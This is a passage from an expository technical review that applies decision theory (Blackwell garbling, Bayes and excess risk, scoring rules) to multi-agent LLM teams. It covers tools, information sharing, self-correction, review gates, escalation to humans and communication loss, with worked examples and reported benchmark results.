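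Ao and colleagues apply the theorem to an extra signal in Corollary 9 of the March version of their paper. Let $M$ be what the final stage already has and $W$ the extra signal. Then

$$V(M, W) \le V(M)$$

for every bounded loss. If $W$ is not redundant given $M$, the inequality is strict for at least one such loss. A redundant signal is one that the holder of $M$ could have simulated, so it can't help with any decision. For any other signal, Blackwell's theorem guarantees a loss function under which it helps, but this need not be the developer's own loss function.

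In the patch example, a fourth test of the same kind is not redundant, but whether it helps depends on the loss.

| Test results available | Expected loss, both errors count 1 | Expected loss, accepting a faulty patch counts 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.148 |

With equal losses, the fourth test does not help because it can at most produce a tie. The fifth nearly halves the error rate. With unequal losses, most of the gain comes from the fourth test, because three passes and one failure are enough to accept a patch, while two passes and one failure are not.

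Whether evidence is redundant also depends on what the final stage already has. In the parity problem, one bit alone is useless for any decision about the sum, but it determines the sum for an agent that already has the other bit. Testing an agent or tool on its own may therefore give a poor estimate of what it would add to a team.

### Whether a second model is new evidence

It is easy to see that a test result comes from outside the team. It is less clear how to classify what a model learned in training. Ao and colleagues place a shared base model in the common signal $B$, while Zhang and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026, count each model's training data $d_m$ as a private signal. Their limit on voting and debate follows from one line of algebra. Any such method produces some result $g$ from the pooled data $d = (d_1, \ldots, d_M)$, and

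$$P(g \mid y) = \sum_d P(g \mid d)\,P(d \mid y).$$

The factor $P(g \mid d)$ doesn't depend on the true answer $y$, so $g$ is a garbling of the pooled data $d$. By Blackwell's theorem, no decision based on $g$ alone can have lower expected loss than the Bayes decision based on $d$.

Suppose the critic on the patch team runs on a different model, which was trained on bug reports about this program. The team's error rate may then fall below 0.104. This is consistent with Proposition 6 whether or not we count the bug reports as evidence. If we count only the log, the critic brought a new signal. If we count the bug reports as well, the limit was below 0.104 from the start, and the critic passed on part of the existing evidence.

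This freedom can make the proposition impossible to test, because whenever a mixed team does better than expected, someone can add the second model's training data to the evidence afterwards. Researchers therefore have to define the common evidence before they see the scores. They could also give the first model, as text, the facts that only the second had learned. If this removes the second model's advantage, the advantage probably came from evidence. Otherwise, the second model probably makes better use of the same evidence, which is a difference in excess risk.

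Zhang and colleagues expect little benefit from adding more large models, because the models' training data overlap so much. They recommend a few agents whose knowledge is as close as possible to conditionally independent, meaning independent once the true answer is known. Kohli's finding that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes fits this advice, although models can also share errors for other reasons, such as ambiguous questions.

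A developer usually can't pool the training data themselves, so Zhang and colleagues combine the models' posteriors. If all the answers are equally likely beforehand, their rule is

$$P(y \mid d_1, \ldots, d_M) \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid d_m).$$

The rule is exact if the signals are conditionally independent. The table applies it to three cases and lists the posteriors for "faulty" in the first two and for "odd" in the third.

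| What each agent holds | Separate posteriors | Combined by the rule | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test result (fail, fail, pass) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The whole log (two fail, one passes) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.985 | 0.8 |
| One of two parity bits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

In the second case, the rule counts the same log three times. The verdict is still right if both errors have the same loss. But if rejecting a sound patch has a loss of 5, the correct posterior of 0.8 favors accepting the patch, while the overconfident 0.985 leads to wrongly rejecting it. In the parity case, each agent's posterior omits the bit the other agent needs, so no method of combining the posteriors can recover the answer, even though the two bits together determine it.

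Zhang and colleagues present conditional independence as an idealisation and don't claim it holds for modern LLMs. Their method scored higher than voting and debate on six multiple-choice benchmarks, so it can be useful even when the assumption is false.

### Tools that repeat what a model knows

A tool such as a search engine can supply evidence that was not in any model's training data, but it can also repeat what the model learned in training. Ao and colleagues tested both cases in March with GPT-4.1 mini. In one test, they used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general and academic knowledge. In the other, they invented 200 entities and their attributes and stored these facts in a database the model could consult.

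| Task and system | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MMLU, one agent without a tool | 90.7% |
| MMLU, one agent with Wikipedia | 87.2% |
| MMLU, one specialist with Wikipedia, one with Semantic Scholar, and an aggregator | 89.8% |
| MMLU, two specialists with Wikipedia and an aggregator | 89.8% |
| Fictional entities, one agent without a tool | 24.3% |
| Fictional entities, one agent with lookup | 82.7% |

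On MMLU, the model scored 3.5 points lower with Wikipedia than without it. A figure caption in the same paper reports a 3.8-point gain from the MMLU tool, which doesn't match this result. Replacing one of two Wikipedia specialists with one that searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, didn't change the score.

The lower score with Wikipedia doesn't contradict Corollary 9, which concerns a decision maker who can ignore a useless signal without doing worse. A real model may search badly or be misled by an irrelevant passage. The agent without a tool was also told to think step by step, while the Wikipedia prompt printed in the paper calls for only the letter of the answer, so some of the 3.5 points may come from the missing instruction.

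On the fictional entities, the model without the tool scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and database lookup raised its accuracy by 58.4 points. The database held the answers, so the errors on the remaining 17.3 percent of questions were failures to use the tool or its reply correctly. Ao and colleagues describe this task as a check on the mechanism, and its design made a large gain very likely. Both conditions used a single agent, so the gain shows how much new evidence can help without a division of roles.

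### Teams that don't pool what they know

A team whose members hold different facts can benefit from them only if the facts reach whoever decides. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark that tests whether LLM agents share what they know. Its 65 tasks follow the hidden profile design from social psychology, in which the facts that everyone has favour a wrong option, while the facts held by single members together point to the right one.

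In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but neither does alone. The remaining two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a massive fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is therefore the right choice, but no single agent can work this out.

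Across 15 models, teams chose the right option 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. Discussion helped on average, since team members were right only 8 to 22 percent of the time beforehand, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best team score, 67.1 percent, but a single copy with all the facts scored 98.1 percent.

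Li and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing how GPT-4.1 agents discussed three of the tasks.

| Condition | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Team, before discussion | 0.8% |
| Team, with a secretary who summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Team, ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Team, told that members' information differs | 36.7% |
| Team, told to share all information | 46.7% |
| Team, one member told to dissent | 49.2% |
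| One agent with all the facts, no discussion | 73.3% |
| Team, every member discloses all its facts first | 96.7% |

The agents could reason from the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that they didn't bring them up. Before anyone mentioned the other facts, many had already agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured. More discussion didn't reliably help. Accuracy rose from 10.8 percent after 5 rounds to 23.3 percent after 15, but was 13.3 percent after 20. In a separate comparison, the gain from discussion fell from 35 points in teams of three to about 1 point in teams of seven, though each of the larger team sizes was tested on only five tasks.

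Forced disclosure gives every agent all the facts, so the task becomes a case of common evidence. The team still scored 23 points higher than a single agent with the same facts. Discussion may have removed some excess risk by letting agents correct one another's reasoning, but three tasks are too few to measure the size of this effect.

Li and colleagues generated 200 candidate tasks, kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without sharing them, and added eight from other sources. The 30.1 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often teams fail in ordinary use. The comparison with a fully informed agent also includes the loss from spreading the facts out, which may be unavoidable if they are in separate organisations or private files. If a developer can't bring the facts together, comparing the team with its best single member is more relevant.

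The agents in HiddenBench also did not know whether the others held different facts, whereas team theory assumes that members know how the information is divided and can agree on a joint rule before they observe anything. The conference version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* adds a simple conversation rule that requires each agent to bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading guess. This rule substantially narrowed the gap between the teams and a fully informed agent across several families of models.

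## When a reviewer improves a decision

The agents in HiddenBench made far better decisions when they had to disclose their facts before deciding. Many systems instead decide first and then have a reviewer go over the draft. The reviewer can reread the same material, run a check, or pass the case to a person. In the table, $H$ is the information the system had before the review.

| Kind of review | Bayes risk $V(H)$ | Excess risk $e(H)$ | Available actions |
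|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the same material | Unchanged | Can fall or rise | Unchanged |
| A check whose result follows from $H$ | Unchanged | Often falls | Unchanged |
| A check on something $H$ leaves open | Falls or stays the same | Can fall or rise | Unchanged |
| Passing the case to a person | Unchanged for the system's own verdicts | Unchanged for the system's own verdicts | One more: escalate |

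### What a critique or a test adds

Suppose the final stage has read $M$, and a reviewer writes a critique using only $M$. The critique is a garbling of $M$, so adding it leaves the Bayes risk at $V(M)$. Ao and colleagues reached this conclusion in March and contrasted self-critique with executable tests, which can lower the Bayes risk.

The contrast holds only if $M$ leaves the test result open. If a test gives the list 3, 1, 2 to a function meant to sort lists, anyone who has the code and knows the programming language can work out by hand whether it passes. The result is then a garbling of the code, even if a computer produces it. LLMs can often work out such results for short programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes QualityFlow, a system in which a model imitates the Python interpreter step by step without running anything. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, it predicted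 test outcomes with precision and recall of at least 98 percent. Running those tests would have given the model very little new information, but running tests on a program of 100,000 lines could give it much more.

A proof checker is the extreme case, because the Bayes risk of judging a proof is zero even without a checker. A checker can still help a real model a great deal. If each of 500 steps has a 0.5 percent chance of containing an error that the model overlooks, the whole argument has only an 8 percent chance of being sound. A checker that rejects every faulty step lets the model retry each one until it is correct. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had such a checker, and it helped them only by reducing excess risk.

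Other tests provide information that the code doesn't determine. For example, a program may send requests to a payment service whose current rules nobody on the team knows. No amount of reasoning about the code can settle whether the service will accept a request, because the code is the same either way. The service's response to a trial request is an exogenous signal.

Tests supplied by the user can also carry information about what the user wants, so a model that receives them along with the request has a more exact specification. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that better code in this setting may come from that specification rather than from the practice of testing first. Tests that an agent writes for itself contain only its own reading of the request, although running them may still reveal how the surrounding software behaves.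 In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), coding agents ran their own new tests 6.45 times on average when they failed to solve an issue and 4.82 times when they succeeded. A long record of test runs is therefore poor evidence of a good patch, but these averages don't show that testing does harm, because hard issues probably prompt more test runs.

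Whether a result is new also depends on who receives it. Suppose the worker reads the code and sends the reviewer only a summary. A test can then lower $V(M)$, because the summary doesn't determine the result, but it can't lower $V(E)$ if $E$ includes the code. The March claim about tests is therefore right for the final stage, but it is right for the whole team only if the test covers something outside $E$. In the patch example, every further test meets this condition because the shared file omits the code.

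### Self-correction without outside feedback

Rereading can change only the excess risk, and for some years the evidence suggested that it usually raised that risk. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's score on a sample of school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one round.

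Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced some of them to the use of the correct answers. The system checked each attempt against the answer key and revised only the wrong ones. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent on the commonsense questions. An answer key is an exogenous signal, and about as strong as one can be. Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements of a writing task clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

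Those models are now old, and the present picture is more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 comparisons on reading questions (BoolQ), 10 of 28 on arithmetic (GSM8K) and 9 of 26 on causal inference (Corr2Cause). A short formula explains much of the variation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

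$$\Delta = (1-A)\,r - A\,d,$$

so revision helps only if $A < r/(r+d)$. Two of Zhang's cases have the same repair rate and opposite results.

| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

The larger model changes a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it starts with so many right answers that its accuracy still falls. The smaller model's first score is very low for school arithmetic, so part of its gain may come from a poor first attempt, as in the writing task.

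By this formula, revision is hard to justify for accurate models. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the best of three models answered 94 percent of problems correctly and repaired 16.7 percent of its errors, while the two weaker models repaired 26.8 and 29.1 percent. At those rates, the best model gains from revision only if it makes fewer than about 1.1 percent of its correct answers wrong.

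Rereading works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) included SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass through the formula. A second look removed about 66 percent of the errors on average across five models. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent. No model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1 percent of the formulas. The formula was in the prompt from the start, so the improvement came entirely from lower excess risk.

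When revising its answers to a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same Claude model changed 12.75 percent from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong. In a word game where a clue has no single right answer, it replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time and scored worse. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other ways of spending the same computation, so their results don't show that revision is the best use of it.

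### Whether the reviewer should be someone else

If rereading can help, a separate reviewer might reread better than the writer does. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake either in the model's own partly written answer or in a message from the user. A model that corrects the user's mistake clearly has the knowledge to correct its own. The measure is

$$1 - \frac{\text{success rate when the mistake is the model's own}}{\text{success rate when the mistake is the user's}},$$

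and it averaged 64.5 percent over 14 models that had no special training for long reasoning. A model with an 80 percent success rate on the user's mistakes would, at that average, succeed on only 28 percent of its own.

This is a good argument for giving the draft to an agent that didn't write it. But adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89.3 percent, and that takes much less computation than a second agent. Tsui had also planted these mistakes. When the user supplied text containing errors that the models had made naturally and had not corrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

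*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 items (code, documents and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, against 21.7 for a second review in the session that produced the work. A single review in the original session scored 27.1, too close to 28.6 to count as different. A fresh-session review therefore seems better than reviewing twice in the original session, but the results don't establish that it is better than reviewing once there.

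Another difficulty with repeated review is that the early rounds remove most of the errors that are easy to find, and a reviewer who must keep looking will eventually object to something sound. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models judged their own answers correctly 70 to 87 percent of the time and that their corrections fixed more than they broke, but that the models became worse at recognising the right answers that remained in the loop.

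### Eight cases with and without the records

In their October revision, Ao and colleagues compared a reviewer who rereads with one who can look things up. In their service-centre task, specialists read the source records and send very short reports to a planner, who must name outside providers for the excess appointments or declare that no solution exists. Before running the agents, they chose eight cases by taking every third one from a list of 24.

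| System | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Planner with the reports | 5 of 8 |
| Reviewer with the same reports | 5 of 8 |
| Reviewer who could also read the source records | 8 of 8 |

The first reviewer could not have improved on the planner's score, because the planner's actions already had the lowest chance of error possible without further reading. Ao and colleagues had drawn the cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate this minimum for each set of reports. The first reviewer's actions also reached it, which rules out carelessness as the reason for the equal scores.

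The best decision based on a report can still be wrong. For example, a source might have no provider with probability 0.4 and one of three providers with probabilities 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, the values used in the 24 cases. If the report reveals only that a provider is available, the best guess is the most likely provider, which is right half the time. A reviewer with the same report can't improve on that guess, even with more reasoning, unless it checks the record, which gives the provider's name.

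The reviewer with the records corrected three of the planner's decisions and made none worse, but eight cases are very few. If the records had made no difference, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 63 percent. The calculation about the reports is more reliable because it uses known probabilities rather than the results of these eight cases.

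The experiment can't show how much rereading helps a planner that reasons badly, because this planner made no reasoning errors for the first reviewer to correct. The perfect score also doesn't show that a separate reviewer is necessary, because the improvement came from the records, which the planner could have used too if it had permission to read them.

### Gates that read only the transcript

Some reviewers work as gates, which accept or reject a proposed change. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that store lessons in a shared memory and proves a limit on gates that see only the text the agents generate, which it calls "self-contained". A grounded gate can also observe something that depends on the environment, such as a test run or the state of a simulator.

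The proof uses two environments that produce identical text. Suppose one model sometimes proposes the note "this service numbers its pages from zero" and at other times "this service numbers its pages from one". Either note may be true, and no one can tell from the transcript which is. A note that helps in one environment harms in the other. Let $v$ be the team's error, between 0 and 1, and let $\kappa$, also between 0 and 1, set the size of a note's effect. Accepting a helpful note changes the error to $(1-\kappa)v$, and accepting a harmful note changes it to $\kappa + (1-\kappa)v$.

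A self-contained gate sees the same text in both environments, so with the same random draws it accepts the same notes. Let $s$ be the sum of the two errors. Each accepted note is helpful in one environment and harmful in the other, so the new sum is

$$s' = (1-\kappa)\,s + \kappa = s + \kappa(1-s).$$

If both errors start at $e_0 \le 1/2$, their sum starts at no more than 1 and can never fall. Their average and the larger of the two therefore stay at or above $e_0$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $e_0 = 0.3$, accepting one note moves the errors to 0.15 and 0.65. A grounded gate accepts only the helpful notes. If a helpful note appears in a quarter of the rounds, the gate's expected error after ten rounds is about 0.08 in either environment.

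The theorem applies to gates with unlimited ability to process text, so it would still apply with a better judge model. But it concerns the worse of two environments, whereas Bayes risk is an average. If experience shows that nine services in ten number their pages from zero, accepting that note once reduces the average error to 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.2. In this example, a text-only gate reduces the average error whenever one environment has a probability above 0.7. The limit also doesn't apply, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, when the transcript proves that an answer is correct.

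Their experiments suggest that ordinary transcripts do contain useful clues.

| Gate | Harmful notes accepted | Helpful notes accepted | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes at all | – | – | 0.65 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text only | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Grounded | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

The text-only gate removed more than half of the original risk, and grounding halved what was left. On SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software repairs, the grounded system solved 72.2 percent and a similar team without a gate solved 58.4 percent. That comparison is harder to interpret because the gate checked repairs with the same repository test harness that determined whether they counted as solved. The system may have benefited from feedback that a developer with incomplete tests wouldn't have.

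### When to pass a case to a person

Escalating a case to a person is a third action, alongside the two verdicts. Theorem 10 in the March version of Ao and colleagues' paper gives a rule for when to escalate, which resembles C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of classifiers that may decline to answer. Let $r(h)$ be the expected loss of the best automatic verdict after information $h$, and let $c(h)$ be the expected loss from escalation, including the person's time, the delay and any mistakes the person still makes.

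Suppose a system escalates with probability $\rho$ when it sees $h$. Its expected loss is then at least

$$(1-\rho)\,r(h) + \rho\,c(h) \;\ge\; \min\{r(h),\, c(h)\},$$

since a weighted average can't be below the smaller of its two terms. The system reaches the minimum by escalating exactly when $r(h) > c(h)$. Averaged over all cases, the lowest possible loss is $\mathbb{E}[\min\{r(H), c(H)\}]$.

In the patch example, $r$ is 0.015 after a unanimous log and 0.2 after a split one. If escalation has a loss of 0.1, only split logs should go to a person. Unanimous logs still contribute 0.008 to the expected loss, and split logs now contribute 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048, so the total falls from 0.104 to 0.056.

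| Loss from escalation | Logs to escalate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | Split | 0.032 |
| 0.10 | Split | 0.056 |
| 0.15 | Split | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.104 |

Most of this gain comes from choosing the right patches to review. Having a person review a random 48 percent of the patches, the same workload, would reduce the expected loss only to 0.102.

The person must also have something to add. If she reads only the same three results, her chance of error on a split log is at least 0.2, and consulting her takes time, so an ideal system would never do it. If she runs two more tests of the same kind, her chance of error on those logs falls to 0.104. Escalation is then worthwhile if her time and the delay add less than 0.096 to the expected loss per case. A real system also has excess risk, so a careful person with only the log may still be worth consulting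 if the system often miscounts.

Ao and colleagues advise concentrating human review on cases with high posterior risk. This follows from the rule if escalation has the same loss in every case, but reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the system. If the reviewer's total loss were 0.25 on split logs and 0.01 on unanimous ones, the system should decide the split logs itself and send the unanimous ones to the reviewer.

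The escalation rule also needs accurate probabilities, even when choosing the best verdict doesn't. A system that counts three agents' readings of the same split log as independent evidence still picks the best verdict, so nobody would notice the mistake from its error rate. But it estimates its risk at 0.015 when the true risk is 0.2. Because 0.015 is below the 0.1 loss from escalating, the system never escalates, and its expected loss stays at 0.104.

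## What messages between agents lose

The patch team's reviewer can read the test log as well as the other agents' messages. In many systems, the last agent has to decide from only a message, often a short summary, instead of the original evidence. The resulting rise in Bayes risk, $V(M) - V(B)$, is the communication loss. In the March version of Ao and colleagues' paper, Theorem 7 reduces the design of a whole network to the choice of one message, and Theorem 8 gives an exact formula for the loss.

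### One encoding in place of many graphs

Suppose every stage has the common evidence $B$, and the final stage sees only a message $M$ that can take at most $K$ different values. A one-bit message has $K = 2$. An encoding $Q(m \mid B)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each message for each value of the evidence. Theorem 7 states that

$$\inf_{\text{graphs}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(A,Y)] \;=\; \inf_{Q} V(M),$$

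where the left side covers every loop-free graph whose final message has at most $K$ values, and the right side covers every encoding with at most $K$ messages.

The proof has two halves. Take any graph. Its last stage chooses an action from $M$ alone, so its expected loss is at least $V(M)$. The earlier stages produced $M$ from $B$ and their random draws, so together they amount to some encoding $Q$ with at most $K$ messages. No graph can therefore do better than the best encoding. For the other half, take any encoding and build a graph with two stages. The first draws a message from $Q(m \mid B)$, and the second takes the best action for that message. This graph has an expected loss of $V(M)$, so the best graph does at least as well as the best encoding. (If no single action is best, the second stage can come as close to the minimum as we like.)

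In the patch example, there are eight possible logs, treating different orders of the results as different logs. There are therefore $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign one of two messages to each log. If the final stage receives only one bit, the system is equivalent to one of these assignments or a random mixture of them, no matter how many planners and critics come before that stage. A mixture's performance is an average over the assignments, so it can't beat the best one.

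If both errors have a loss of 1, the best one-bit message is the majority verdict, which keeps the error rate at 0.104. If accepting a faulty patch has a loss of 5 instead, the lowest expected loss is 0.312 with the majority verdict and 0.264 with a message that reports only whether all three tests passed. With four possible messages, the sender can report the number of failed tests, which is the best message for every loss function.

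The limit applies only to what the last stage receives, so earlier agents can write to one another at any length. If the last stage can read the evidence itself, as the patch team's reviewer can, there is no communication loss. The theorem also requires common evidence, so it doesn't cover teams whose members see different evidence, such as Witsenhausen's two controllers.

Two older theories pose similar problems but measure a message by its mutual information with the evidence instead of by the number of values it can take. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, look for a short code that keeps as much information as possible about a target. In the notation used here, they minimise

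$$I(M;B) - \beta\, I(M;Y),$$

and Yu and colleagues' score for messages has the same form. Economists study people who can pay attention to anything but not to everything. In the theory that Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review in *Rational Inattention*, a decision maker may choose a signal of any form but pays for each unit of mutual information, or, in Christopher Sims's 2003 model, has a fixed supply of it. Rational inattention is the closer relative of Theorem 7, because the decision maker's own loss function determines which details are worth keeping.

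### The distance between two posteriors

A message can lose information without changing the error rate. A reader who learns only that most tests failed has a posterior of 0.896 for "faulty", while a reader of the full log has 0.985 if the tests were unanimous and 0.8 if they were split. All three posteriors lead to the same verdict, but the reader who sees only the majority verdict can't tell which patches to send to a person. If escalation has a loss of 0.1, the reader of the full log escalates only the split cases and has an expected loss of 0.056. The reader of the majority verdict estimates a risk of 0.104 for every patch, escalates them all, and has an expected loss of 0.1.

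We can measure such losses by having the final stage report a probability for each value of the target instead of a verdict. A scoring rule $s(q, y)$ is the loss from reporting the probabilities $q$ when the true value turns out to be $y$. It is proper if honesty is always a best policy, which means that for all $p$ and $q$

$$\sum_y p(y)\,s(p,y) \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\,s(q,y).$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than the true belief $p$ does worse on average. The two most common examples are the logarithmic loss, $-\log_2 q(y)$, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true value and 0 for the others. If a reader gives "faulty" a probability of 0.8, the logarithmic loss is 0.32 bits and the Brier score is 0.08 when the patch is faulty, and they are 2.32 bits and 1.28 when it is sound.

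The divergence of a scoring rule is the extra loss to expect from reporting $q$ when $p$ is correct:

$$D_s(p,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\big[s(q,y) - s(p,y)\big].$$

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives it a second meaning, as the value to a forecaster of the news that moves their belief from $q$ to $p$. Theorem 8 applies this to messages. If $M$ is a garbling of $H$, then

$$V(M) - V(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_s(\pi_H, \pi_M)\big],$$

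so the communication loss is the average divergence between the posterior before the message replaced the evidence and the posterior after it.

Under a proper rule, the best report is the posterior itself, so the two Bayes risks are $V(H) = \mathbb{E}[s(\pi_H, Y)]$ and $V(M) = \mathbb{E}[s(\pi_M, Y)]$. For fixed values of $H$ and $M$, the probability of each $y$ is still $\pi_H(y)$, because $M$ adds nothing about the target once $H$ is known. The expected difference between the two scores is therefore the sum of the differences for each $y$, weighted by $\pi_H(y)$. This sum is by definition the divergence between the two posteriors, and averaging it over $H$ and $M$ completes the proof. The mathematics is older than its use for LLMs. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) derives a similar identity for targets with two values, comparing seeing the evidence with knowing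 only the prior.

For the two common scoring rules, the formula becomes

$$\text{logarithmic: } I(Y; H \mid M), \qquad \text{Brier: } \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi_H - \pi_M \rVert^2 .$$

The first is the information about the target that $H$ would still add for someone who has read the message. The second is the average squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. When the message is the majority verdict, the probability of "faulty" shifts by 0.089 for unanimous logs and 0.096 for split ones. The probability of "sound" shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, so each squared distance is twice the squared shift, and the average is 0.017.

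| Message to the final stage | Lowest error rate | Rise in Brier score | Rise in log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failed tests | 0.104 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority verdict | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| First test result only | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.316 |
| Whether any test failed | 0.248 | 0.166 | 0.301 |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.331 | 0.594 |

Sending the first result gives a lower error rate and Brier score than sending "at least one test failed", but a slightly higher logarithmic loss. A developer therefore needs to know how the final stage will use a message to judge its quality.

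Theorem 8 covers plain verdicts too. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) points out that any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, which scores a report by the loss from the action that would be best if the report were correct. For patch verdicts, the divergence under this rule is zero whenever the message leaves the best verdict unchanged, so a message giving the majority verdict doesn't raise the error rate. If the reader learns only the first result, the verdict changes on the 16 percent of logs where the first test is the odd one out. The chance of error on those logs rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which accounts for the whole increase in the overall error rate from 0.104 to 0.2 (0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096).

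### Losses along a chain

Suppose each agent in a chain writes its message from the previous message alone, starting with $M_0 = H$. Under the logarithmic loss, the total communication loss after $L$ messages is

$$V(M_L) - V(M_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{i-1} \mid M_i).$$

No term is negative, so a later agent can't restore what an earlier one left out. If the worker passes on the number of failures, the first term is zero. If the critic then passes on only the majority verdict, it loses 0.075 bits. If a third agent relays the verdict but reverses it one time in ten, it loses another 0.205 bits, which brings the total loss to about 0.28 bits and raises the lowest possible error rate to 0.183.

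An ideal reader would know about the reversals and lower its confidence from 0.896 to 0.817. A reader that doesn't know about them and reports 0.896 has a further loss of 0.04 bits, which is excess risk.

The losses add up under any loss function, because the difference between the first and last Bayes risks is always the sum of the differences between neighbouring stages. Logarithmic loss differs only in that each of these differences is a mutual information. A chain with more stages doesn't necessarily lose more, since ten agents that each copy the number of failures lose nothing. The total loss also can't exceed the 0.594 bits of information in the log. In Anchan and Sen's model, each handoff adds a fixed penalty, and the total has no such limit because each handoff leads to a new part of the task.

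### Passing on an exam question

Ao and colleagues tested relays on the 200 four-option MMLU questions from their tool experiments. In the three-stage relay, the first agent read the question and wrote two or three paragraphs explaining it and identifying the fields of knowledge involved. The second agent saw only that analysis and reasoned through the choices. The third saw only the second's text and picked a letter.

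| System | GPT-4.1 mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Two stages | 41.2% | – |
| Three stages | 43.5% | 37.0% |
| Five stages | 22.5% | – |

The experiment's design makes these very large drops likely. The later agents never saw the question, and the prompt told the first agent not to answer it. The prompt also didn't ask for a copy of the question or its options, so a good analysis could easily leave out something the next agent needed. Most teams with roles work differently. In Chun and Ahmed's chain, for instance, the solver and the reviewer both receive the task. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when a message replaces the source, not about planners and reviewers in general.

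Communication loss alone can't explain a five-stage score below 25 percent, because an ideal receiver with a useless message would do no worse than guess, and guessing gives 25 percent. If the true score is below that, some of the errors must be excess risk, perhaps because the last agent trusted a misleading analysis or failed to settle on one of the letters. The observed shortfall is small, though. Ao and colleagues' 1.8-point margin of error treats 1,993 runs as independent, but those runs repeat the same 200 questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

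The slightly higher score with three stages than with two also shows that information loss isn't the only thing affecting performance. In a single chain, an ideal reader can't do better at a later stage than at an earlier one, but a real middle agent can reason through the choices and make the last agent's work easier.

Ao and colleagues tried to connect the drops to Theorem 8 by recording the probabilities that GPT-4.1 mini gave to the four letters. Accuracy tended to drop more on questions where the relay moved these probabilities further from the single agent's, with a correlation of 0.72 for three stages and 0.44 for five. But the probabilities are the model's estimates, not true posteriors, so the divergence includes the receiver's mistakes. The single agent was usually right, so any shift away from its answer tends to both increase the divergence and reduce accuracy.

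On a subset of 50 questions, three stages scored 75.2 percent when the message was a list of four probabilities and 58.1 percent when it was prose. Under common evidence, a correct posterior has zero communication loss for every loss function. But giving a probability for each option also requires the first agent to attempt the question, which the prose prompt forbade. Part of the 17-point gain may therefore come from letting that agent answer.

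### When the evidence arrives but doesn't help

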